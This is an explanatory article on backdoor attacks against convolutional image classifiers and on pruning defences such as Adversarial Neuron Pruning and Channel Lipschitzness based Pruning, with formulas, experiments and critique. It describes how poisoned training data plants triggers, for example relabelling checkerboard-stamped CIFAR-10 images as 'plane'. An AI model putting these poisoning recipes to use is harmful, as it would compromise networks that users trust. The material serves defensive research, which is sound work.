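# Sensitivity to weight and neuron perturbation as a marker of backdoor channels in convolutional networks

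## Backdoors in image classifiers and the channels that carry them

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures correctly. When a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the classifier assigns it a class the attacker chose, called the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a backdoored road-sign recogniser that performed about as well as a clean one, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

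Training a network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud provider to do it or download a finished network, which exposes them to backdoors. They then check the network on their own test images, but a backdoored network passes because none of those images contains the trigger. Users have no obvious way to tell whether the network's several million parameters hide a backdoor.

Some researchers look for the backdoor in the network's internal units. A small share of these units seems to produce most of the backdoor's effect, and they tend to be unusually sensitive. Researchers have defined this sensitivity in two ways. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) introduced Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes units that disrupt the whole network when they are slightly altered. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng,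 Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposed Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), which removes units whose output could change greatly in response to a small change in the image.

### Channels, batch normalisation and pruning

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. A channel is one feature map together with the weights that produce it. Strictly speaking, each number in the map is the output of one neuron, and all the neurons in a channel use the same filter, but much of the pruning literature, including ANP, calls the whole channel a neuron.

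Most modern networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) gives each feature map one scale and one shift, which apply at every position. After training, the mean and standard deviation are also fixed, so the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition per channel. Both pruning methods use this simplification. ANP perturbs the scale and shift instead of the filter, and CLP treats the convolution and normalisation as one linear layer.

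Pruning a channel means setting its weights to zero. The layer keeps its shape and the rest of the network is unchanged, but the channel now outputs the same constant for every image, so it carries no information about the input. Wu and Wang keep the bias (the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum) because removing it can reduce accuracy further. Neither ANP nor CLP retrains the remaining weights.

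Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its layers come in blocks, and a shortcut around each block adds the block's input to its output. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including planes, frogs and horses.

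Wu and Wang count 4,810 prunable units in this network, against 11 million individual weights. The standard layout adds up to exactly that figure:

- 64 channels in the opening convolution
- 3,840 in the four stages, each of which has four convolutions, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels per convolution in turn
- 896 in the three extra convolutions on shortcuts where the width changes
- 10 output units, one per class

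All but ten of the units are therefore channels. Deciding which of 4,810 units to keep takes far less data than adjusting 11 million weights. Wu and Wang say this is why ANP can work with 500 clean images.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, the attacker stamps the trigger on a random share of the training images, changes their labels and trains the network. The trigger predicts the new label perfectly, so learning the association lowers the network's training error.

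Wu and Wang's version for CIFAR-10 puts a 3 by 3 black-and-white checkerboard in the bottom right corner of 5 percent of the images in the nine classes other than "plane", and relabels those images "plane". On the full training set, this relabels 2,250 images, which increases the plane class from 5,000 images to 7,250 and reduces every other class to 4,750. After 200 passes through the data, their network classified 93.73 percent of clean test images correctly and 99.97 percent of test images with the checkerboard as planes.

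Those two percentages are the measures that nearly every experiment reports. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without a trigger. For the attack success rate (ASR), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the formula

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

where $f$ is the network, $T$ adds the trigger to image $x$, and $y$ is the image's true class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfectly honest network would score about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 just by calling planes planes. A low ASR does not mean that the network now gets triggered images right, however. A triggered frog that comes out as a cat counts as a failed attack.

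An all-to-one attack has a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next, and the last class to the first. The network must still recognise the object to give the neighbouring label, so ASR should be limited to roughly the level of clean accuracy. Consistent with this, an all-to-all BadNets network that Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 94.60 percent clean accuracy and 93.89 percent ASR, while their all-to-one version had an ASR of 100 percent.

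Relabelled images make an attack easier to detect, since anyone who looks at a frog labelled "plane" will see that something is wrong. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such images among 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, and ranked the whole set by how badly that classifier did on each image. The worst 300 contained about 20 of the poisoned images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, therefore separates dirty-label attacks, which change labels, from clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to correctly labelled images.

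The obvious clean-label attack, which only stamps a trigger on correctly labelled images, works poorly. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one of the ten target classes passed 50 percent ASR, even at the highest poisoning rate they tested. A network that can recognise a plane by its wings has no reason to learn the checkerboard trigger. They therefore altered the images slightly to make the true class hard to recognise, which left the trigger as the easiest cue.

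Five attacks recur throughout the literature on pruning:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image and changes its label.
- Blend comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who mix a faint picture-sized pattern, such as random noise or a cartoon, into the whole image.
- The input-aware attack comes from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, who train a second network to draw a different trigger for each image, so that one image's trigger does not work on another.
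- WaNet comes from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, who bend the whole image with a slight, smooth warp and add no new content to it.
- The clean-label attack is that of Turner and colleagues; in Wu and Wang's version, 80 percent of the plane images carry checkerboards in all four corners.

For their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran all five attacks in all-to-one form on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 97 percent, with clean accuracy between 93 and 95 percent. They class both the input-aware attack and WaNet as "dynamic", but WaNet, unlike the input-aware attack, applies the same warp to every image, and only the resulting pixel changes vary.

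### Finding the channels responsible

Evidence that particular units carry a backdoor dates from the earliest work on the attack. Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters in their handwritten-digit networks that appeared to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in their road-sign networks, but they did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

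To test what these neurons did, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 and retrained the final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The multiplication lowered accuracy on triggered images from 61.6 to 45.1 percent. This is better evidence than a picture of activations because it shows that the neurons influence the network's output. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9 to 68.3 percent, which suggests that the neurons were somewhat active on ordinary Swedish signs too.

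A backdoor channel is best defined as one whose removal lowers ASR much more than it lowers clean accuracy. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) make a similar idea precise in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. They measure the network's error on the true class of triggered images before and after pruning one channel. If the error falls by more than a chosen threshold, they count the channel as a backdoor channel. Because the test prunes one channel at a time, it would miss two channels that could each sustain the backdoor alone, since removing either would change little. They also explicitly assume that at least one backdoor channel exists, an assumption every pruning defence needs in some form.

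A cheaper quantity to compute is the trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng and colleagues define in the CLP paper. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ it is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of test images, $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's feature map for image $x$, and $\delta$ adds the trigger. One runs each image through the network with and without the trigger and subtracts one feature map from the other. The double bars denote the size of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the formula averages this size over the images. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found a few channels in some layers with a TAC far above the rest.

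TAC values can be compared only between channels in the same layer, because early layers have larger feature maps and so more entries to add up. A blended pattern or a warp alters pixels all over the image, so it is likely to change the activations of many early channels that have nothing to do with the target class. TAC also measures only how much a channel's activation changes, not whether that change affects the output.

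A defender cannot compute TAC, because the formula contains the trigger $\delta$, which only the attacker knows. The defender has the network and perhaps a few hundred clean images. A defender who did know the trigger would have little need for TAC, since retraining on triggered images with their correct labels removes the backdoor more directly. Researchers use TAC by planting a backdoor themselves, computing TAC, and checking whether another quantity, which a defender could compute, identifies the same channels.

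### Two meanings of "sensitive"

Both ANP and CLP rest on such a substitute, and the literature describes both as measures of channel sensitivity. They measure different things.

For a channel halfway through ResNet-18, the earlier layers turn the image into the channel's feature map, and the later layers turn that map, along with many others, into a class. The channel's sensitivity, in the sense that matters for ANP, is how much altering the channel changes the network's output. ANP changes the channels' parameters by small relative amounts, chosen to harm the network's performance on clean images as much as possible. This sensitivity depends heavily on the layers after the channel, and measuring it requires some images on which to evaluate the network.

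Sensitivity can also mean how much a channel's output changes when the image changes. CLP measures sensitivity in this sense by computing a Lipschitz bound for each channel, which is an upper limit on how fast the channel's output can change as the image changes. The bound depends on the channel's own weights and the layers before it, and computing it requires no images.

(There is even a third sense. In their pre-activation paper, Zheng and colleagues give the name "sensitivity" to the fall in error on triggered images when a channel goes. Like TAC, that quantity requires the trigger.)

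A channel can be sensitive in one of the two main senses but not the other. One channel might respond strongly to any fine checkerboard texture while the later layers give it almost no weight. CLP would flag it, and ANP would have little reason to. Another might barely change from one image to the next but have a large effect on the output if altered directly, and the results would then be reversed. A backdoor that runs through a single channel requires the trigger to change the channel's activation and that change to affect the output. CLP assesses the first link and ANP the second.

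Zheng and colleagues argue that their sense of sensitivity, a channel's response to changes in the input, "comes closer to the essence of backdoor attack". A backdoor does begin with a small change to the input, but a channel that responds strongly to the trigger carries no backdoor unless it also affects the output. It is hard to see why the response to the input should matter more than the effect on the output. Both methods also consider the worst case instead of the trigger itself. The input change that would move a channel most may look nothing like the attacker's pattern, and the most damaging change to a channel may not resemble what the trigger does to it. An ordinary channel can therefore score high on either measure, and experiments are needed to show how often that happens.

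## What happens when a backdoored network's channels are perturbed

Wu and Wang slightly rescaled every channel in networks with and without a backdoor, choosing the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. They left the images unaltered, whereas attackers who want a trained network to misclassify an image usually alter the image. The backdoored networks misclassified more images and assigned most of those to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger.

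### How the perturbation works

Each channel passes its weighted sum, plus its bias, through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. In ResNet-18 this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Wu and Wang multiply the weights by one number close to 1 and the bias by another, so that the channel outputs

$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} + (1+\xi)\,b\big).$$

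Here $\mathbf{v}$ contains the outputs of the previous layer, $\mathbf{w}$ contains the channel's weights, and $b$ is its bias. The relative changes to the weights and bias are $\delta$ and $\xi$, respectively, so $\delta = 0.1$ makes every weight in the channel 10 percent larger.

All the weights in a channel share one $\delta$, so the perturbation cannot change the pattern that a filter detects. It can only change how strongly the channel responds to that pattern and the level at which the response begins. This restriction makes the experiment more informative, because changing weights individually could create a new route to any class, whereas rescaling relies mostly on what the network learned in training.

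Each unit has its own $\delta$ and $\xi$, which makes 9,620 numbers for the 4,810 units of ResNet-18. Wu and Wang choose them all together by solving

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta},\,\boldsymbol{\xi}\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_V}\big((1+\boldsymbol{\delta})\odot\mathbf{w},\ (1+\boldsymbol{\xi})\odot\mathbf{b}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, $\mathcal{D}_V$ is a set of clean images, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average cross-entropy loss, which grows as the predicted probability of the correct class falls. $\odot$ denotes multiplying each unit's parameters by that unit's own factor, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest relative change allowed. The result is called an adversarial neuron perturbation.

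Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so Wu and Wang approximate the solution with projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent. The search starts from random values within the budget. Each step calculates how a small change in each $\delta$ and $\xi$ would affect the loss, moves them in the direction that raises it, and returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Wu and Wang took 300 steps of size 0.001.

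A search like this finds a damaging perturbation but may miss the worst one. If it uses only the sign of the gradient, as is common, each value moves by 0.001 per step and can travel at most 0.30 in total. At a budget of 0.30, the permitted range is 0.60 wide, so a value that starts near one end cannot reach the other. The true worst case at the larger budgets is therefore probably somewhat worse than the measured one, for both benign and backdoored networks.

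### Three networks under the same budget

The main comparison used three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was benign, one had the BadNets checkerboard backdoor, and one had an input-aware backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image. The target class was "plane" in both backdoored networks. The input-aware network had a clean accuracy of 93.89 percent, about the same as the BadNets network, and an ASR of 98.49 percent.

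Wu and Wang perturbed one benign and two backdoored networks at budgets up to 0.30 and measured their error rates on clean images. Errors rose with the budget in all three networks. At any given budget, both backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

They also measured the share of predictions that went to each class. With equal numbers of test images per class, an accurate network assigns about 10 percent of them to each class, so a class with a far larger share must include misclassified images. The benign network's predictions shifted towards classes that nobody had targeted, such as cat (class 3 in CIFAR-10). Both backdoored networks classified most of the misclassified images as planes, and the plane share rose far above its level in the benign network.

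The maximisation does not favour planes, since any wrong answer raises the loss. Pushing every image towards "plane" even lowers the loss on the genuine planes, which are a tenth of the images. The search still ended at that class, which suggests that perturbing the network pushes images towards it unusually easily.

The benign network's drift towards cats shows that errors can concentrate in one class without a backdoor. The stronger sign of a backdoor is that the errors concentrated in the class the attacker chose. But Wu and Wang used "plane" as the target in all their all-to-one and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, so they never checked whether changing the target would change where the errors concentrate. Damaged ResNets seem unlikely to default to planes, given what the benign one did, but a backdoor aimed at frogs would have been a more direct test.

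The comparison also uses only three networks, and the five random runs behind the curves appear to be repeated searches on those same networks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, saw the same pattern in their own ResNet-18 networks, although their results varied considerably between random starts of the search.

### Ruling out the extra planes

The BadNets training set has more images labelled "plane" than any other class (7,250 against 4,750). This imbalance might bias the network towards "plane" when its evidence is weak, as it is after a perturbation. The errors would then be caused by the class counts rather than the trigger.

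To test this, Wu and Wang trained a second benign network on a set with the same class counts, but replaced the mislabelled images with real images of planes from a public collection. Under perturbation, this network's error rate was almost the same as the original benign network's, and it classified far fewer images as "plane" than the BadNets network did.

They also tested a backdoor that leaves the class counts alone. The sinusoidal signal attack (SIG) lays a wave pattern over 80 percent of the plane images and changes no labels, so every class keeps its 5,000 images. The SIG network reached 93.64 percent clean accuracy and 94.26 percent ASR. It made more errors under perturbation than either benign network, and most of them were planes. The four networks fill a two-by-two comparison:

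| | 5,000 images in every class | 7,250 planes, 4,750 in each other class |
|---|---|---|
| **No backdoor** | Lower error rate; errors drift to untargeted classes such as "cat" | Almost the same error rate; far fewer images sent to "plane" than with BadNets |
| **Backdoor** | SIG: higher error rate; most errors are planes | BadNets: higher error rate; most errors are planes |

The differences correlate with the backdoor, not with the class counts. Another possible cause of the fragility is the 2,250 wrong labels in the BadNets training set, since fitting wrong labels might make a network fragile even without a trigger. But the SIG training set has no wrong labels, and its network was fragile in the same way.

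Wu and Wang trained the input-aware network jointly with the second network that generates its triggers, but they do not describe a benign control trained in a similar way. Some of the input-aware network's extra sensitivity could therefore come from this training procedure.

### Why a small change might switch a backdoor on

Wu and Wang propose that a backdoor channel's output is close to zero on clean images and rises when the trigger appears. A suitable perturbation raises the output without the trigger, and the later layers then respond as they would to a triggered image.

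Suppose that on some clean image the channel's weighted input is 0.5 and its bias is −0.55. The sum is −0.05, so the ReLU outputs 0. With a budget of 0.4, which is ANP's default, the perturbation can enlarge the weights by 40 percent and shrink the bias by 40 percent:

$$1.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.55) = 0.7 - 0.33 = 0.37.$$

The silent channel is now active, and any budget above about 0.048 would have activated it. In a channel that is already active, with a weighted input of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, the same budget raises the output from 0.6 to 0.84, an increase of exactly 40 percent. The budget limits the change in each term but not in their sum. In the silent channel, two large terms almost cancel, so a modest change to each can make their sum positive.

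For a weighted input $a$ and a bias $b$, the largest sum that the perturbation can reach is

$$a + b + \epsilon\,(|a| + |b|).$$

Some silent channels therefore stay silent. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −2, a budget of 0.4 raises the sum only to −0.5. If both terms are negative, no budget below 1 can make the sum positive.

Wu and Wang's explanation has a gap. Their main text considers a dormant channel whose weighted input and bias are both positive. If two positive terms add up to almost zero, both must be tiny, and multiplying them by 1.4 leaves them tiny. The mechanism depends on one term being positive and the other negative, but they discuss negative terms only in a footnote. Perturbations in earlier layers can also change the channel's input, which may activate a channel that its own $\delta$ and $\xi$ could not.

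Batch normalisation can cancel a perturbation that multiplies a channel's weights and bias by the same factor. Suppose the channel's sums for two images are 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalisation turns them into −1 and 1. If the perturbation multiplies the weights and bias by 1.4, the sums become 1.4 and 4.2, with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so normalisation again gives −1 and 1.

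The cancellation is complete when the layer computes its mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images, as it does in training. In a finished network both values are fixed, so part of the change would get through. Wu and Wang avoid the problem by perturbing the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ instead. If $\hat{z}$ is the normalised sum, the ReLU then receives

$$(1+\delta)\,\gamma\hat{z} + (1+\xi)\,\beta.$$

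Both parameters act after the normalisation, so nothing later in the same layer cancels the change. The example above also applies here, with $\gamma\hat{z} = 0.5$ and $\beta = -0.55$.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that backdoor channels are dormant on clean inputs. *UNIT* (2024) compares the activations of selected backdoor neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, and reports far higher values on the triggered ones. In a clean network, adding a BadNets trigger made no visible difference. These results support the claim that triggers strongly activate backdoor neurons, but they don't establish that the neurons are inactive without the trigger. The road-sign neurons that Gu and colleagues studied seem to have been somewhat active on clean signs. Wu and Wang's proposed mechanism is plausible and explains why the errors go to the target class, but they did not observe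 it directly and do not report which channels became active under their perturbation.

There is another possible source of fragility, which a theorem about weight changes helps to identify. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, consider the margin of a correctly classified image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They also assume a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the network's parameters, a limit on how far the scores can move per unit of change in the parameters while the image stays the same. They prove that any parameter change $\Delta\theta$ that alters the prediction must satisfy

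$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_p \;\geq\; \frac{\text{margin}}{2^{(p-1)/p}\,L}.$$

The number $p$ determines which norm measures the size of the change. A perturbation budget limits the largest single entry, which corresponds to $p = \infty$, and the factor in front of $L$ is then 2. With the $\delta$ and $\xi$ values as the parameters, no perturbation within a budget below the margin divided by $2L$ can change the prediction. For example, if the margin is 4 and $L$ is 20, the prediction stays the same at any budget under 0.1.

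A network can be fragile because its scores change sharply when its parameters change, or because its margins on clean images are narrow. The dormant-channel explanation concerns the first cause. Wu and Wang measured neither the sensitivity of the scores nor the margins, so narrow margins could account for part of the higher error rate. Narrow margins would not easily explain why the network misclassified images as planes, unless the plane score was only slightly below the correct class's score on most images.

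### From a sensitive network to sensitive channels

Wu and Wang perturbed all the channels at once and measured the output of the whole network, so their experiment does not establish their conclusion that the neurons sensitive to perturbation are "strongly related to the injected backdoor". The error curves could look the same whether ten channels held all the extra sensitivity or thousands each contributed a little.

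In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) measured how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Using CIFAR-10 and PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, they calculated the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and its trace is the total curvature over all directions.

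Networks backdoored with four different attacks all finished training in sharper minima than a benign network. The difference was small early in training and became prominent as the networks approached their final accuracy and ASR. Karim and colleagues attribute it to the need to fit clean and poisoned data at once. Their supporting theorem compares upper limits on curvature, and a higher limit does not imply higher curvature, so the measurements are better evidence. Both the measurements and a theorem in *CLIBE* (2024) for a simplified text classifier agree with the finding that backdoored networks are more fragile. However, a steep direction among millions of weights can involve any number of channels.

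The results from benign networks further weaken the inference. These networks also made more errors as the budget grew, though Wu and Wang describe their sensitivity as much weaker. A benign network has no backdoor channels, so its errors must come from ordinary channels, and a backdoored network presumably contains similar ones. Wu and Wang conjecture that some sensitive neurons are unrelated to the backdoor. They add that a large budget makes more neurons sensitive, which can make the backdoor-related ones harder to pick out.

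A backdoor's location may also depend on how the attacker planted it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), which studies backdoors in pre-trained networks and in the data used to adapt them, argues that guessing the responsible neurons from the network alone is unreliable because a backdoor is not guaranteed to activate in any particular place. If so, success against BadNets would not show that sensitivity identifies the right channels for every attack.

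To link sensitivity to particular channels, researchers have to identify and remove the channels that make the network unstable, then see whether the attack success rate (ASR) falls much more than clean accuracy. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) does this, and in Wu and Wang's main tests it cut ASR from above 92 percent to below 4 percent for all six attacks.

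## Pruning the channels that react most to perturbation

ANP gives every unit in the network a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the unit's weights. It trains the masks on clean images under adversarial neuron perturbation, then removes the units whose masks end up near zero.

### How ANP learns the masks

Each mask should end as 0 (remove the unit) or 1 (keep it), but 4,810 units allow far too many combinations to try. Wu and Wang therefore let the masks take any value in between and look for the values that solve

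$$\min_{\mathbf{m}}\;\big[\alpha\,L_{\text{clean}}(\mathbf{m})+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pert}}(\mathbf{m})\big].$$

The vector $\mathbf{m}$ contains the masks, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the masked network's loss on clean images, and $L_{\text{pert}}$ is its loss on the same images after the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two losses. At the default of 0.2, $L_{\text{pert}}$ counts four times as much as $L_{\text{clean}}$.

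In the perturbed network, a channel with mask $m$ outputs

$$\sigma\big((m+\delta)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}+(1+\xi)\,b\big).$$

Because $\delta$ adds to the mask, a lower mask limits how far the perturbation can amplify the channel. Take the silent channel from the earlier example, with a weighted input of 0.5, a bias of −0.55 and a budget of 0.4. With a mask of 1, the perturbation can raise its sum to 0.37 and activate it. With a mask of 0, the highest sum is

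$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.55) = 0.2 - 0.33 = -0.13,$$

and the channel stays silent. Any mask below 0.26 has the same effect. In networks with batch normalisation, the mask acts on the learned scale, as the perturbation does.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of up to 128 clean images and draw a random starting value within the budget for every $\delta$ and $\xi$.
2. Move each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, and return any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.
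3. Hold the perturbation fixed and adjust the masks to lower the whole objective.
4. Return any mask below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.

ANP runs for 2,000 rounds, or about 500 passes through the data when there are 500 images. It then sets every mask below 0.2 to 0 and the rest to 1.

The search for a perturbation takes one step here, compared with 300 in the experiment on whole networks. If the gradient keeps its sign, half of the random starts end at the full budget and the rest are spread evenly between zero and the full budget, so the average change is three quarters of the budget. A single step takes little computation. ANP took 241.5 seconds in Wu and Wang's tests, compared with 93.8 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains the network's weights on the same clean images.

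In the formula, the mask and $\delta$ enter the perturbed loss only as a sum, so a small change in either has the same effect on the loss. ANP's update pushes a channel's mask up, to at most 1, if weakening the channel would raise the perturbed loss. It tends to lower the mask if strengthening the channel would raise that loss, which fits the idea that a perturbation activates dormant backdoor channels.

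The clean loss pushes the mask up for any channel that helps classify ordinary images. A low mask thus indicates that amplifying the channel does harm and that the network can classify clean images without it. A channel that is sensitive but useful may keep a high mask.

### Results with 500 images and with 50

Wu and Wang trained their backdoored networks on 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set and drew the clean images for ANP from the other 10 percent. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent, averaged over five runs of ANP.

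| Attack | Before (accuracy / ASR) | ANP, 500 images | ANP, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73 / 99.97 | 90.20 / 0.45 | 86.62 / 0.45 |
| Blend | 94.82 / 100.00 | 93.44 / 0.46 | 88.12 / 5.70 |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 93.89 / 98.49 | 92.62 / 0.88 | 88.54 / 1.84 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.10 / 92.88 | 92.79 / 0.86 | 85.66 / 1.43 |
| Clean-label | 93.78 / 99.94 | 92.67 / 3.98 | 86.73 / 0.23 |
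| SIG | 93.64 / 94.26 | 93.40 / 0.28 | 89.54 / 2.85 |
| Average change | | −1.47 / −96.44 | −6.46 / −95.51 |

With 50 images, about five per class, ANP still removed most of the attack, but accuracy fell more than four times as far. Wu and Wang write that ASR always dropped below 5 percent here, but they report 5.70 percent for Blend, with a standard deviation of 8.87, so at least one run must have had a much higher ASR. Their tables give the same BadNets ASR for 500 and 50 images (0.45 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.17), which may be a copying error.

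Giving ANP 5,000 clean images reduced the average accuracy loss to about half a point, but ASR was higher than with 500 images, at 3.34 percent for BadNets and 2.13 percent for Blend.

Fine-tuning on the same 500 images lowered ASR less than ANP did on average, and lowered accuracy more. At a high learning rate, it lowered ASR by 94.55 points and accuracy by 7.04. At half that rate, accuracy fell by only 3.53 points, but Blend still had an ASR of 47.17 percent. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method that removes the last convolutional layer's least active channels and then fine-tunes, lowered ASR by 76.33 points and accuracy by 2.00. ANP's lead over Fine-Pruning could come from selecting channels by sensitivity rather than dormancy, or from pruning every layer rather than one, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

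Average accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning repair that raised average accuracy on a 100-class dataset by 0.72 points, while the worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points. Wu and Wang don't report per-class accuracy, so an average loss of 1.47 points could be spread evenly or fall mostly on one or two classes.

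### Why removing more channels can work worse

Wu and Wang also varied the perturbation budget and the number of steps in the search, using 500 clean images and the Blend attack. They report how many units ANP removed each time:

| Budget | Steps | Units removed | Share of 4,810 | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 3.3% | 65.19 | 93.62 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 3.9% | 13.40 | 93.07 |
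| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 4.9% | 1.06 | 92.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 5.4% | 0.90 | 92.72 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 4.8% | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 5.0% | 1.30 | 94.07 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.8% | 5.30 | 93.57 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 6.2% | 31.34 | 94.28 |

A more thorough search removed more channels at both budgets, but it removed more of the backdoor at the small budget and less at the large one. Removing 296 channels at the large budget left an ASR of 31.34 percent, while removing 259 at the small budget left less than 1 percent.

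Wu and Wang attribute ANP's difficulty to ordinary channels that become sensitive when the perturbation budget is large. A single perturbation step exploits this sensitivity only partly, whereas ten steps flag so many channels that ANP cannot tell the backdoor channels from the ordinary ones.

The result depends on which 296 channels were removed, as well as on the number. If they included all 233 channels from the one-step run, removing the other 63 would have had to restore a backdoor that was nearly gone. That is possible in principle, since removing ordinary channels weakens the evidence for an image's true class. Something similar happened when Wu and Wang trained the masks for only 20 rounds and then removed channels in order, smallest mask first. ASR fell to 6.28 percent when they had removed 4 percent of the channels, but rose again once they had removed more than 10 percent.

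In that short run, however, clean accuracy had already dropped to 86.65 percent. With 296 channels removed from the Blend network, it was 94.28 percent, about half a point below the original and higher than with 233 removed. Because this drop was so small, the ten-step search seems more likely to have missed some backdoor channels and removed many that did little for any task. Comparing the channels removed in the two runs would test this explanation, but Wu and Wang don't report which ones they shared. They also don't report how much these figures vary between runs, and one bad run could account for part of the 31.34 percent.

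Outside such extremes, the settings matter less. Against BadNets, ASR stayed below 4 percent for every $\alpha$ up to 0.6, and accuracy stayed at 90 percent or more when $\alpha$ was at least 0.1. Wu and Wang consider perturbation budgets from 0.2 to 0.7 workable, although 0.2 left an ASR of 7.45 percent. Larger budgets reduced accuracy because the masks no longer converged to a good solution.

### How the share depends on the layer and the architecture

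A backdoor can occupy far fewer channels than the roughly 5 percent that ANP removes from ResNet-18. Wu and Wang planted one in a small network for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner of the image. The network had 48 channels in two convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units.

Before pruning, accuracy was 99.34 percent and ASR 99.99 percent. When ANP could prune only convolutional channels, it removed 2 of the 48, both in the second layer. ASR fell to 0.43 percent and accuracy to 99.04 percent. When it could prune only the fully connected layer, it removed 150 of the 512 units (29 percent), leaving ASR at 4.42 percent and accuracy at 92.48 percent, both worse than after pruning only channels. When it could prune both, it removed 8 units in total, and ASR fell to 0.32 percent.

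One suggested explanation is that a simple trigger mostly engages early layers. A related reason is that each of the 512 units in the fully connected layer can draw on the two channels' output, so the signal may be spread over much of that layer. In another MNIST network, which was fully connected, ANP had to remove 560 of 2,000 units (28 percent) to bring ASR down to 1.93 percent, and accuracy fell from 98.08 to 93.86 percent. The number of units that "carry" a backdoor therefore depends on the layer being counted.

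The best share of units to prune also differs between convolutional architectures. Wu and Wang compared BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, VGG-19 (which has no shortcut connections) and the compact MobileNet-V2. ResNet-18 reached a low ASR only after about 5 percent of its units were pruned, while MobileNet-V2 lost much of its accuracy if more than 5 percent were pruned. MobileNet-V2 also needed a perturbation budget of 0.2, because training the masks failed at 0.4.

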